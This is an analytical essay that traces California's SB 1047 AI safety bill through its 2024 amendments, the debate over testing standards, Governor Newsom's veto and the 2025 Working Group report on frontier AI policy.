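Wiener accepted the amendments at the hearing, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said her years as a regulatory lawyer had made her want a bill that people could understand and follow. The Chamber's representative, Ronak Daylami, agreed that the bill was now a more straightforward list of requirements. She still opposed it and still called its pre-training requirements "impossible", but her example was now the duty to be able to shut a model down.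 The committee passed the bill 8 to 0, with its three Republicans not voting, according to *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024). The amended text came out on 20 June.

| | 5 June text | Committee's amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Models that need testing | Covered models without an exemption | Every covered model |
| What the tests must support | Reasonable assurance of no hazardous capability, with a safety margin | Reasonable assurance that neither the model nor its derivatives pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
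| Timing | Tests after training; certificate up to 30 days after release | Assessment before use or release; certificate up to 30 days after release |
| Official guidance | Developer must implement it | Developer must consider it |
| Outside audit | As appropriate | Certificate from an accredited auditor, from 2028 |

### From a capability to a risk

Staff described the change from "hazardous capability" to "critical harm" as a cleanup. The bill had used both terms, and the definition of each relied on the other. But the rewrite also changed what developers had to determine.

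A model has a hazardous capability if, for example, experts can get it to design a pathogen, however well its owner guards it. Risk also depends on who can reach the model, what the safeguards block, and how likely anyone is to try to misuse it. A company that kept such a model on its own servers behind good filters might reasonably conclude that the model posed no unreasonable risk of a catastrophe. The old text would also have let the company release the model, but only after classifying it as one for which a hazardous capability had not been ruled out. The new text had only one category. For a company that published its model's weights, a hazardous capability was much more likely to mean an unreasonable risk, because anyone could remove the safeguards.

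The amendments kept the reasonable assurance standard, so a developer's tests had to give *reasonable* assurance that its model did not pose an *unreasonable* risk. This wording is awkward because it puts one judgment of degree inside another. The amendments also removed the margin for safety and the rule that a model failed if it came close to being dangerous. A developer could now fairly argue that a model that came close had passed.

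The list of harms changed in a way that matters for the biology experiment. It no longer compared harms with a world without covered models, because staff thought that comparison was too broad. They wrote that a robot on a stabbing spree might escape the bill because its maker could have picked up a knife. The new list instead excluded harms from information that a model outputs if that information is publicly accessible elsewhere. Staff admitted that this was imperfect, since the information online might have come from another advanced AI.

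The analysis does not discuss a bigger problem. Suppose the volunteers with the model do much better because it collects steps from 30 published papers and puts them in the right order. Because every step is public, the resulting harm would not count as a critical harm on a literal reading, even though the experiment had measured a large increase in what amateurs could do. The old definition would have counted it, because that definition was based on how much harder the harm would be to cause without the model.

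### A wider testing duty

Abolishing the exemption meant that developers would no longer certify to the state that their models were free of hazardous capabilities, and that none could avoid testing. Every company with a covered model had to write a protocol and, before using or releasing the model, assess whether it was "reasonably capable of causing a critical harm". Earlier versions had let a company with a weaker model skip testing by citing a stronger one. Under the 5 June text, test results could also reach the state a month after the model's public release.

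The duty widened most for derivatives, meaning copies of a model and versions that other people have modified. The old text exempted derivatives from most duties even if the original developer owned them, and staff noticed that a developer could in theory avoid those duties by copying its own model to other machines and releasing the copy. They closed this loophole by making the original developer responsible for both the model and its derivatives. That developer stopped being responsible for a derivative only if somebody fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, which made it a new covered model with a new developer.

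The 5 June text had set that limit at 25% of the original training compute. The new limit was about the same for a model just over the threshold of 10^26 operations, but it fell to 3% for a model trained with 10^27. The largest developers would therefore have been responsible for much less of what other people did to their models.

Even so, staff doubted that developers could meet this requirement, writing, "It is not clear that this is possible." According to a leaked specification that staff cited but warned might be unreliable, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (word fragments). Staff also cited OpenAI's advice to customers that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. That is roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one part in 65 million of GPT-4's training data. A developer would be responsible for any fine-tuning between that amount and nearly a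 third of the compute that made a model covered.

By Jack Clark's 2024 estimate of the price of compute, a fine-tuning run at the upper limit of 3 × 10^25 operations would cost between $20 million and $30 million. Chris Painter, the policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told the committee that testing a model for the capabilities in the bill took weeks and cost from hundreds of thousands of dollars to a few million. (METR took no position on the bill.) A developer with that testing budget could not afford even one such run, so it would have to try cheaper modifications and extrapolate.

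For a model that cost $100 million to train, Painter put the cost of testing at a single-digit percentage of the training cost. That is good evidence against a different objection, that companies could not afford such tests, at least on the models of the day. He was careful about what the tests would provide, describing it as "early evidence" that a capability was absent.

More developers now had to test, but the bill became less specific about how. Earlier versions required the protocol to explain how the tests used fine-tuning by outside experts trying to bring out dangerous abilities. The committee replaced this with a general duty to describe how the tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications. It also deleted the rule that held developers responsible for weaknesses in testing that NIST or a competitor had already identified, since that rule existed only to decide when an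 exemption was unreasonable. It deleted the protection for good-faith errors for the same reason. A court could still have treated a known weakness as evidence that a developer's assurance was not reasonable, but the bill no longer required this.

The protocol still had to contain enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

### The ban on release and the first mandatory audit

The committee also prohibited developers from using a covered model commercially or publicly, or releasing it, if there was an unreasonable risk that it could cause or enable a critical harm. The earlier text had told developers to "refrain" from releasing such a model. After consulting Merriam-Webster, staff concluded that this arguably only required a developer to try its best, a reading that the new wording ruled out. That reading seems strained, since most people would understand an instruction to refrain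 from smoking as a ban.

The parallel rule about training was also dropped, so a developer no longer had to hold off training because of an unreasonable risk. Instead, it had to take reasonable measures to keep its models from posing one. This change did more to address the Chamber's point about judging models that don't yet exist than removing the exemption did, although the analysis does not present it that way. The problem partly remained, because before training, the protocol had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

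From 1 January 2028, a developer would also need a certificate of compliance from an outside auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The Frontier Model Division would accredit the auditors. Earlier versions of the bill had created an accreditation scheme but left its use optional, and the Future of Life Institute had complained in the spring that companies would be grading their own homework.

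It is less clear what exactly the auditor would assess. The certificate was to cover the developer's compliance with all its duties. Some of these are easy to check, such as whether the company wrote a protocol and followed it. Compliance with the ban on unreasonable risk is much harder to check, because the auditor would have to form its own view of the model, and the amendments gave it no testing standard to apply. The three-and-a-half-year delay gave the state time to write standards and accredit auditors, but it also meant that until 2028 developers would base their assurance on their own tests.

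Jacqui Irwin, a Democratic member of the committee, warned that governments find it very hard to hire people with this kind of technical expertise. Wiener agreed and said the state would have to pay the necessary salaries.

Wiener was less accurate about what testing would do for a developer in court. He told the committee that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe had happened and the developer had not done its safety evaluation, and that a developer who had done the evaluation was "protected". The bill contained no such protection, so companies had more reason to worry than he suggested. A company that tested thoroughly and then released a model despite an unreasonable risk would still have broken the new ban. A court could order a company to delete a model only in response to harm or an imminent threat, but the bill did not limit civil penalties in the same way.

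### Greenblatt's objection

Some of the bill's supporters regretted losing the exemption. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, had argued in *Thoughts on SB 1047* (2024) that the bill was good on the whole, largely because of the exemption. He expected the first models above the compute threshold to have no hazardous capabilities. He thought perhaps three frontier companies would have to test their models properly, and other developers could claim the exemption before training by pointing to a stronger model that had already passed. When the committee removed the exemption, he added a note that this made compliance more expensive without improving safety.

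His argument about cost is strong. A company training a model plainly weaker than several others on the market would now need a protocol, an assessment, annual certificates, eventually an audit, and security that could hold off sophisticated attackers. The security would probably cost more than the tests. Greenblatt thought such a company could still argue that its model was too weak to be dangerous, and he continued to think the bill would do more good than harm. But the company would have to make that argument as part of meeting these duties, and could not use it to avoid them.

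The committee replied that models above the threshold were inherently risky, but this does not answer his point. Compute was only a rough proxy for risk, and the exemption was meant to correct for harmless models that exceeded the threshold. In the same analysis, committee staff conceded that models at the threshold "may end up being completely harmless".

There are better reasons for what the committee did. The exemption let developers decide that the law mostly did not apply to them, and Greenblatt's own post raises the worry that they might get away with "claiming exemptions while doing a bad job with capability evaluations". The shortcut for weaker models could also have spread one company's mistake to all the companies with less capable models. And the amendments let the Frontier Model Division raise the compute threshold by regulation from 2027, which was another way to exempt harmless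 models. So "without improving safety" goes a little too far. The committee moved the decision from the developer to the state, but this meant that every developer over the threshold would have all the bill's duties for at least two years.

### The July text

The Assembly Judiciary Committee passed the bill on 2 July (Foley & Lardner, 2024), and the next version followed a day later. Wiener had promised to work with the committee on enforcement and whistleblower protection, and Bauer-Kahan had deferred to it on liability.

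The Privacy Committee's testing scheme remained in the bill. A summary that the law firm Orrick (2024) published on 19 July gives the same definition of a covered model, including the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which staff had doubted developers could accept. Reasonable assurance remained the standard until Wiener replaced it with reasonable care in August.

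## August 2024: reasonable care replaces reasonable assurance

On 23 July 2024, while SB 1047 was waiting for a vote in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic sent the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, a letter headed "support if amended". Anthropic (2024) agreed with Wiener that AI companies had too little incentive to manage catastrophic risks on their own, but it would not support a bill that let the state fine a company for an inadequate safety plan before anyone had been hurt.

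Anthropic objected to the July text mainly because nobody yet knew what an adequate plan looked like. The text required a developer's tests to support reasonable assurance against catastrophe, and the attorney general could sue if they did not. Anthropic thought this might work in a mature industry, but best practices in AI safety were still a subject of original research. It cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy, a company rulebook that calls for stronger safeguards as tests find more dangerous capabilities. The company's leaders had spent months drafting the policy, and they still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic also feared that a new state agency with no experience building frontier models would get the rules wrong.

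Anthropic proposed to rely on deterrence. Each developer would have to publish a safety and security protocol but could decide what went into it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a developer failed to publish or follow its protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The developer could be liable even if someone else had misused its model. Anthropic argued that a laptop maker can do nothing to stop a terrorist from using its laptop to plan an attack, but an AI developer can train a model not to help and should therefore have to investigate how people might misuse it.

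Deterrence is known to weaken when the harm is very large, because a company can't lose more than it is worth, and a mass-casualty attack could cause more damage than that. Anthropic presented it as an advantage that skeptics could ignore catastrophic risks "at their own peril", but other people would bear most of the harm.

Anthropic also asked for two changes to the testing rules. It considered it impractical for a developer to describe every later test in reproducible detail before starting training, which can take months. It also pointed out a possible catch-22, different from the Chamber of Commerce's, in which a court could read the bill as barring outside testers from accessing a model until somebody had tested it.

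### What Wiener accepted

The committee passed the bill by 11 votes to 3 on 15 August, according to FastDemocracy, with amendments that adopted many of Anthropic's suggestions. Nathan Calvin explained the amendments in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill.

| Anthropic's request | Bill after the August amendments |
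|---|---|
| Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | Adopted; reasonable care also replaced reasonable assurance |
| Let the developer decide the protocol's content | Partly adopted; the bill still listed what a protocol had to cover |
| Stop requiring fully specified tests before training | Adopted; developers recorded specific tests before release |
| Stop expecting fully reproducible tests | Partly adopted; the records still had to let others repeat the tests |
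| Remove perjury | Adopted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted, but another agency took over its main tasks |
| Limit enforcement before harm to three situations | Partly adopted; fines were limited, but court orders were not |
| Publish protocols | Adopted, and extended to audit reports |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Not adopted; the limit stayed at 72 hours |

Calvin said the standard changed because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. He also noted that reasonable care is already the most common standard in tort law, the body of law on compensation for injuries.

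The amendments named four factors for a court to consider in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol and its implementation were worse than, comparable to or better than those of developers with comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

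None of these factors was conclusive. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who signed the open letter *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, argued that the standard would freeze safety practices because the safest legal strategy would be to copy everybody else. The third factor partly supports this argument. But it would also have counted in favor of a company that did better than its competitors, and matching them would not have been a complete defense. American courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless. In 1932, a federal appeals court found tugboats unseaworthy because they lacked radios, which few tug owners supplied.

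The amended bill no longer required certificates signed under penalty of perjury. Instead, a chief technology officer or more senior executive had to sign a statement of compliance and send it to the attorney general every year, as well as within 30 days of a model's first release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had argued on 2 August that executives could not safely swear to something as imprecise as the risk that a protocol would fail. It predicted that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the statements less informative. This is plausible, since companies already do something similar in their warnings to shareholders.

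The claim that developers would go to prison for mistakes was much less plausible, since perjury requires a knowing falsehood. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) adds that perjury convictions are rare and that the usual civil liability for lying to the government still applied, so removing the perjury provision might have changed little in practice.

The Frontier Model Division's main tasks went to the existing Government Operations Agency. The agency would update the compute thresholds, write binding rules for auditors and issue safety guidance, which developers would have to consider but would not have to follow. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, including experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, would have to approve the thresholds, rules and guidance.

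The change to penalties weakened the testing duty more. The state could now fine a developer only if its violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped its tests would therefore not have been fined if the model it released turned out to be harmless.

Under the amended bill, the attorney general could still have asked a court to order a developer to comply before any harm occurred. Calvin said such orders would be hard to get, because California courts grant them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Anthropic still considered them a possible "vector for overreach". Brookings described the amendment as allowing the attorney general to sue only when critical harm was imminent or had already happened, but this overstates the limit, because the bill allowed these earlier orders and the harm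 that triggered a fine did not have to be a critical harm.

In exchange, the public would have learned much more. Under the earlier versions, developers would have sent their protocols to the state, and the public would have seen summaries. The amended bill required developers to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions for public safety, trade secrets and other confidential information. The attorney general could demand the full versions. Two members of Congress who opposed the amended bill, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), still called this a positive change.

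In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain, and that companies like his could feasibly comply. This is useful evidence about feasibility because Anthropic would have had to do the testing.

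Amodei also argued that requiring companies only to disclose their safety practices was not enough, because they could adopt very weak ones and face nothing worse than public disapproval. He wanted a stronger incentive as well, such as liability for catastrophes. He thought detailed rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices were better established.

### Testing in the enrolled bill

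The enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the final text that both houses approved at the end of August, required the developer to write a protocol before training a model. The protocol had to include a testing procedure that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" whether the model, or versions of it that other people modified, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The procedure could take safeguards into account. As in earlier versions of the bill, the protocol also had to explain how the tests dealt with post-training modifications and with the use of the model to create another dangerous model.

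The developer no longer had to name specific tests and passing results in advance. Calvin's reason was that testing is often iterative. A team may discover halfway through training that a model is unexpectedly good at chemistry and need an unplanned test. That is a good reason to let developers add tests, but a weaker one for dropping the passing results, which had made a disappointing score harder to explain away. The protocol still had to state its requirements objectively enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them, but a developer could satisfy that rule by promising to run a test without saying what result would be concerning.

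The developer would have had to meet the next duties before releasing the model or using it for anything other than training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. This included use inside the company, so a developer would have had to assess a new model before its own engineers could use it to write software. The exception for evaluation dealt with Anthropic's catch-22 by letting outside testers work on the model before the assessment was complete.

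The developer then had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". It had to record the specific tests and results in enough detail for third parties to repeat the procedure, and keep the records for as long as the model was available plus five years. For a hacking test, the records would presumably need to include the instructions, tools, time limits and number of attempts, because no one could repeat the test from a score of 0 out of 20 alone.

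The enrolled text of SB 1047 did not require developers to publish their test results, only to keep records of them, although Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* described the amended bill as requiring publication. The attorney general would have received the outcome of the assessment in the statement of compliance, due within 30 days of release, and auditors could have seen any unredacted material they needed. An independent scientist could have read the published protocol but would have had no right of access to the records or the model.

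A developer could still release a model if its assessment found a risk of critical harm, but it had to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards. It could not release or use the model if the remaining risk was unreasonable.

Unlike the other main duties, this ban did not mention reasonable care. On a literal reading, a developer could have taken every reasonable precaution and still broken the law because its model posed an undetected risk. The practical difference would probably have been small. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable, and a court would probably have judged that by what people could have known at the time.

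The enrolled bill kept the June rule that the original developer was responsible for modified versions of its model until someone else's fine-tuning passed a compute threshold, and added that the fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million. The cost threshold made no immediate difference, because at 2024 prices anyone who passed the compute threshold would have spent more than that. But as computing became cheaper, someone could have passed the compute threshold for less than $10 million, and the original developer would have remained responsible. Calvin presented the cost threshold as permanent protection for people who modify open models, though it could have become a burden for the original developer.

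The drafting of this provision, one of the bill's most disputed, was also clumsy. Read literally, the definition of a modified version seems to include fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. That would leave out the cheap fine-tuning that people use to remove safeguards. A court would probably have rejected this reading, since the bill directed courts to interpret it liberally and separately required tests to address post-training modifications.

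The August text also required every developer of a covered model to hire an independent auditor each year from 1 January 2026, two years earlier than in the June text. However, the audit was no longer a condition for putting a model on the market. The auditor had to assess the developer's internal controls and report any violations it found, and the developer had to publish a redacted version of the report.

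The state's binding rules for auditors were not due until 2027, so the first audits would have relied on "best practices for auditors". Those practices would have been enough to check whether a company had kept its records and followed its protocol. But the auditor also had to assess whether the company had taken reasonable care, which meant judging whether its tests were good enough. In August, Anthropic worried that an auditor with a poor set of rules could effectively create the detailed testing standards that the amendments had tried to avoid.

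### The biology test under each standard

In the earlier biology experiment, 5 of 20 volunteers with the model wrote a workable plan, compared with 2 of 20 without it. This result met the developer's own pass mark but did not rule out a large effect.

Under reasonable assurance, a court would ask whether the result and the developer's safeguards together provided reasonable assurance that the model posed no unreasonable risk. The experiment provides very little evidence about whether the model is safe, so the developer would need to rely on its safeguards. If the developer had published the weights, those safeguards would count for little, and it would probably lose. Showing that nobody in the industry knew how to run a better experiment would not help much, because the evidence would still be inadequate.

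Under reasonable care, a court would ask what a sensible developer would have done when designing the experiment and after seeing the result. The developer in the example does badly on the design. If the model really raised the success rate from 10% to 25%, a standard significance test with groups of 20 would detect the increase only about one time in seven. A statistician could have calculated this before the developer recruited anyone. Using a test that a dangerous model would usually pass is poor evidence of care, even if the developer followed its protocol exactly.

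The court would then consider what a better experiment would have cost. In negligence cases, judges commonly weigh the burden of a precaution against the probability and severity of the harm it might prevent. METR's policy director had told the Assembly that testing a model for the dangerous capabilities covered by the bill cost a few million dollars at most. By this reasoning, a larger study with a one in a thousand chance of preventing a $10 billion disaster would be worth $10 million. A company that had spent $100 million on training would have trouble justifying a study with only 40 volunteers.

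Suppose instead that the developer recruits 400 volunteers, consults outside biologists, and runs a second study in a laboratory, but the results are still ambiguous because nobody knows how to measure the last steps of making a weapon. It keeps the weights private and blocks the relevant requests. Under reasonable assurance, it might still have to delay release, since collecting evidence carefully does not make the evidence conclusive, but under reasonable care it has a good defense. The August amendment mattered most in such cases, where a developer does good work but the available science is inconclusive.

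The amendments also changed when these questions would reach a court. Under the July text, the attorney general could seek a fine for the weak experiment alone. The enrolled bill allowed a fine only if there was harm or an imminent threat, so an early case would probably be about whether a judge should order the company to test again or withdraw the model.

After an attack, the attorney general would also have to connect the violation to the harm. The sponsors' summary says judges often ask whether the attacker would have succeeded anyway. If a proper study would have revealed the danger and led the company to block the attackers' requests, the connection is fairly clear. If the attackers used the model only to translate a few emails, the size of the study hardly matters. A writer in Lawfare wanted to avoid much of this argument by making developers strictly liable, so that they would pay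 for harm from their systems whether or not the attorney general could prove their safety plans inadequate.

The August text was stricter about biology in one respect. The June exception might have covered a weapons recipe that a model assembled from published papers, but the enrolled version excluded only information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". Calvin gave an expert synthesis of obscure virology papers as an example of what the narrower exception would not cover.

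### Objections to the tests

Some opponents criticized the testing duty as if it were much stricter, saying developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. In a letter opposing the bill, Caltech researchers called this degree of confidence "virtually impossible", according to Brookings.

Brookings agreed that certainty was impossible, because it is hard to bring out everything a large model can do and best practices for doing so were still developing. But when the Caltech letter appeared, the bill required only reasonable assurance, which it expressly distinguished from certainty. Brookings thought the misunderstanding of this standard had probably helped to get it removed. It expected reasonable care to bring less rigor in safety but more legal certainty, because courts could draw on hundreds of years of precedent.

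Industry groups as well as university researchers misdescribed the bill. On 9 August, CalChamber (2024) still told readers that developers had to make a positive safety determination before training, a requirement that Wiener had made optional in April and the Assembly had removed in June. After the August amendments, NetChoice (2024) and other groups complained that developers would have to provide "reasonable care" that their models would not create harm, using the new phrase as though it still meant an assurance about the outcome.

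Brookings was right about the text but did not answer Andreessen Horowitz's better objection. The firm had complained that the definition did not explain how much confidence, short of certainty, was enough. It also argued that without standard metrics and benchmarks, neither companies nor auditors would know what a good assessment looked like. The reasonable care standard made this problem less severe by letting a court compare a developer with its peers, but it did not specify in advance how many volunteers a developer should recruit.

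Other opponents made the same point about the state of the science. Academics from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California objected to the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting and 'capability' assessment". Lofgren and Eshoo called the available standards, benchmarks and evaluations "significantly underdeveloped". The trade associations SIIA and CTA (2024) said no standards existed for measuring the risk of misuse.

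On the other side, current and former employees of leading AI companies wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" to test whether the most powerful models could cause severe harm. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) lists the signatories, including Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligent AI.

These two positions are more compatible than they look. Developers can run an experiment to find out whether a model helps amateurs plan a biological attack, and a large positive result would be alarming whether or not a standards body had approved the method. But in 2024 they had no agreed way to decide when a negative result was good enough. The critics' argument was therefore stronger against the bill's early versions, which required developers to exclude a danger, than against the enrolled bill, which required a careful attempt to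 find one. The ban on release still required a judgment about the risk that remained after testing.

In its 6 September request for a veto, CalChamber (2024) asked whether it could ever be reasonable to go ahead with a model if the developer could not eliminate the possibility of critical harm. Under ordinary negligence law, it can be. Carmakers, for example, sell cars knowing that some drivers will kill people with them. But the more severe a possible disaster is, the more precautions are reasonable against even a small chance of it. For a pandemic, there is no obvious point at which a developer has tested enough. The state's guidance might eventually have set one, but it was not due until 2027.

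### Objections to liability and scope

Much of the campaign had little to do with whether the tests would work. CalChamber objected that a developer would be responsible for what others did to its model years later, and compared this to making an engine designer guarantee every vehicle anyone might build around the engine. The comparison overstates the duty, because the enrolled bill required reasonable care and excluded harms that the developer's model had not caused or materially enabled. But a developer did have to consider modifications it could not control.

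This mattered most for companies that published their models' weights. Brookings noted that a determined person could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A court would therefore have had good reason to ask how dangerous such a model was without its safeguards. Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the open letter, predicted that the bill would kill the development of open models, including those used in safety research. His prediction seems too strong, because the bill would mainly have held back models in which tests had found a serious capability.

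Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, separately objected to the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, which they cannot do once other people have copies. Brookings considered the earlier wording ambiguous. The August amendments settled the matter by limiting the requirement to models and copies the developer controls.

NetChoice and its allies also objected to the bill's focus on model development and wanted the state to regulate misuse instead. Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model, including startups. Brookings replied that the firm had misread the definition of a developer. A startup that spent less than $10 million modifying someone else's model had no testing duties, though it might have had fewer models to build on if large companies stopped publishing them.

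OpenAI's (2024) letter of 21 August was mostly about who should regulate AI. The company argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, that the federal government had the necessary expertise, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Wiener answered that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). This was slightly unfair, because OpenAI did object to state officials enforcing the safety protocols, but it did not argue that the required tests were impossible or that it could not run them.

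## September 2024 to June 2025: the veto and the expert report

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover. He did not mention testing, reasonable care or audits, although legislators and companies had argued about them for most of the year.

He also accepted much of Wiener's case. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wanted developers to adopt safety protocols, with enforceable consequences for "bad actors". He thought California might be justified in acting alone if Congress did nothing, which in effect rejected OpenAI's main argument against the bill.

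| Newsom's reason | What it concerns | The enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, specialized models may be just as dangerous, so the bill could give a false sense of security | Choice of models | Covered only models above a compute threshold and a cost threshold |
| The bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data | Choice of models | Imposed the same duties whatever the model's use |
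| The bill might curtail innovation | Both | Put the testing duties on developers of covered models only |
| Rules must keep pace with the technology | Both | Let developers choose and revise their tests, and had an agency update the compute threshold |
| The bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI capabilities | Both | Required developers to test their models and record the results |

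### How well the reasons fit the bill

The bill's text supported Newsom's point about smaller models. The agency responsible for updating the compute threshold could not have changed the $100 million cost test, which would have been adjusted only for inflation under the California Legislature's enrolled text. If a company had trained a cheap model only on virus genomes, the agency could not have brought it under the bill, however dangerous it was.

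This is an odd reason for a veto, though, because the natural remedy would be to impose the testing duties on smaller developers as well. Earlier that month, Newsom had said the bill would "have a chilling effect on the industry", according to TheWrap's *Newsom Vetoes Artificial Intelligence ‘Safety’ Bill*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper asking whether anyone in California believed that Newsom had rejected the bill for not being comprehensive enough. Mowshowitz suspected that the real reason was worry about the industry, successful lobbying or presidential ambition. He may be right, but the weakness of Newsom's stated reason does little to show which unstated reason was the real one.

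The veto can be read more charitably, because Newsom wrote that the key question was whether to regulate by cost and computation or by a system's "actual risks". A law based on actual risks would cover some small models and leave out some large ones. But somebody has to test a model to find out its actual risks, so without a filter such as compute, either every developer has to test or the state has to guess which models are risky.

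The objection about deployment conflates two kinds of harm. If a bank uses a model to approve loans, the danger depends heavily on that use. But someone seeking help with a pathogen needs only a chat window, and the same model may also be used for customer service. SB 1047 was about catastrophes, so its testing duties applied to the developer and the model. It set no standards for the "basic functions" that Newsom said it burdened, and a shop that used a covered model to answer customers would not have had to test anything. He was right only in the narrower sense that a developer planning harmless uses would have owed the same duties as any other, though it could have shown more easily that the risk was reasonable.

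The complaint about adaptability is even weaker. The bill provided for yearly reviews of the developers' protocols and the compute threshold, and SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, defines the models it covers less flexibly.

Newsom's demand for empirical evidence was the closest he came to addressing the dispute about testing. He did not define "empirical trajectory analysis", but he presumably meant a study of how quickly capabilities were growing and which dangers would follow. He had some grounds for wanting one, since Wiener himself had conceded that tests on existing models had found no hazardous capabilities.

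In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" because some of the leading minds in AI had helped craft it. This is an appeal to authority. A better answer would have been that testing by developers is one of the main ways to get the evidence Newsom wanted, and that the veto left this testing voluntary.

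Wiener also said that Newsom had attacked the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office should have raised its criticisms while the bill could still be amended. This seems fair. The bill had gone through ten amended versions, and Newsom's general warning in May against overregulation was not much help to its drafters. Nathan Calvin, whose organization had sponsored the bill, called the veto a "dangerous gamble" with public safety. The California Chamber of Commerce was pleased, and its president, Jennifer Barrera, said in a statement that the bill would have stifled AI innovation.

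Mowshowitz expected Newsom to make things worse by regulating uses of AI. He thought California would end up with an ever-growing list of things that companies must not let an AI system do, and would do nothing about dangerous models. The experts Newsom appointed took a different direction, at least on frontier models.

### The Working Group and its draft

Newsom announced the experts on the day of the veto. According to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), he asked them to help develop "workable guardrails" grounded in the science-based trajectory analysis he had found missing from SB 1047. The group became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer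 Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley.

Li and Joseph Gonzalez, who became one of the group's senior advisors, had both publicly opposed SB 1047. But the reviewers of the group's draft included Yoshua Bengio, one of the bill's best-known supporters, so the report was hard to dismiss as the work of one side.

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) promised in an update that December to publish a draft, take public comment and issue a final report by summer. The draft appeared on 18 March 2025. CalMatters reported that the group suggested more disclosure by developers, independent evaluation of advanced models, protection for whistleblowers and possibly a system for informing the government about dangerous capabilities.

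Wiener and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, praised the draft, and Wiener said he was considering which recommendations to put into SB 53. The draft endorsed no bill, which made such broad approval easier to get. Jonathan Mehta Stein, who chaired the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, complained that it mostly urged lawmakers to wait and see. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had supported SB 1047, called it progress but wanted specific recommendations for particular companies.

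The group received more than 60 submissions. Some commenters doubted that the state needed new rules. The AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*, for example, asked the group to explain why existing laws were not enough. Others pointed to the shortage of agreed evaluation standards or to California's lack of technical staff. In response, the group added new evidence about risks, a discussion of the First Amendment and sharper criticism of compute thresholds.

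It published the final version on 17 June, while President Trump was pressing Congress to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Newsom presented the work in the Office of the Governor of California's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025) as proof that California would carry on regardless.

### The case for starting with transparency

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) starts from a dilemma described in an international scientific report led by Bengio. A government that acts early, on limited evidence, may adopt useless rules, but one that waits may act too late. The California report proposes "evidence-generating policy", in which the first rules should reveal what companies know so that later rules can rest on better information.

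Bommasani and colleagues also took a much broader view of evidence than Newsom had in his veto message, which praised efforts against "demonstrable" and "known" risks. They counted simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened. They pointed out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. By that standard, it is hard to see why SB 1047 was insufficiently empirical.

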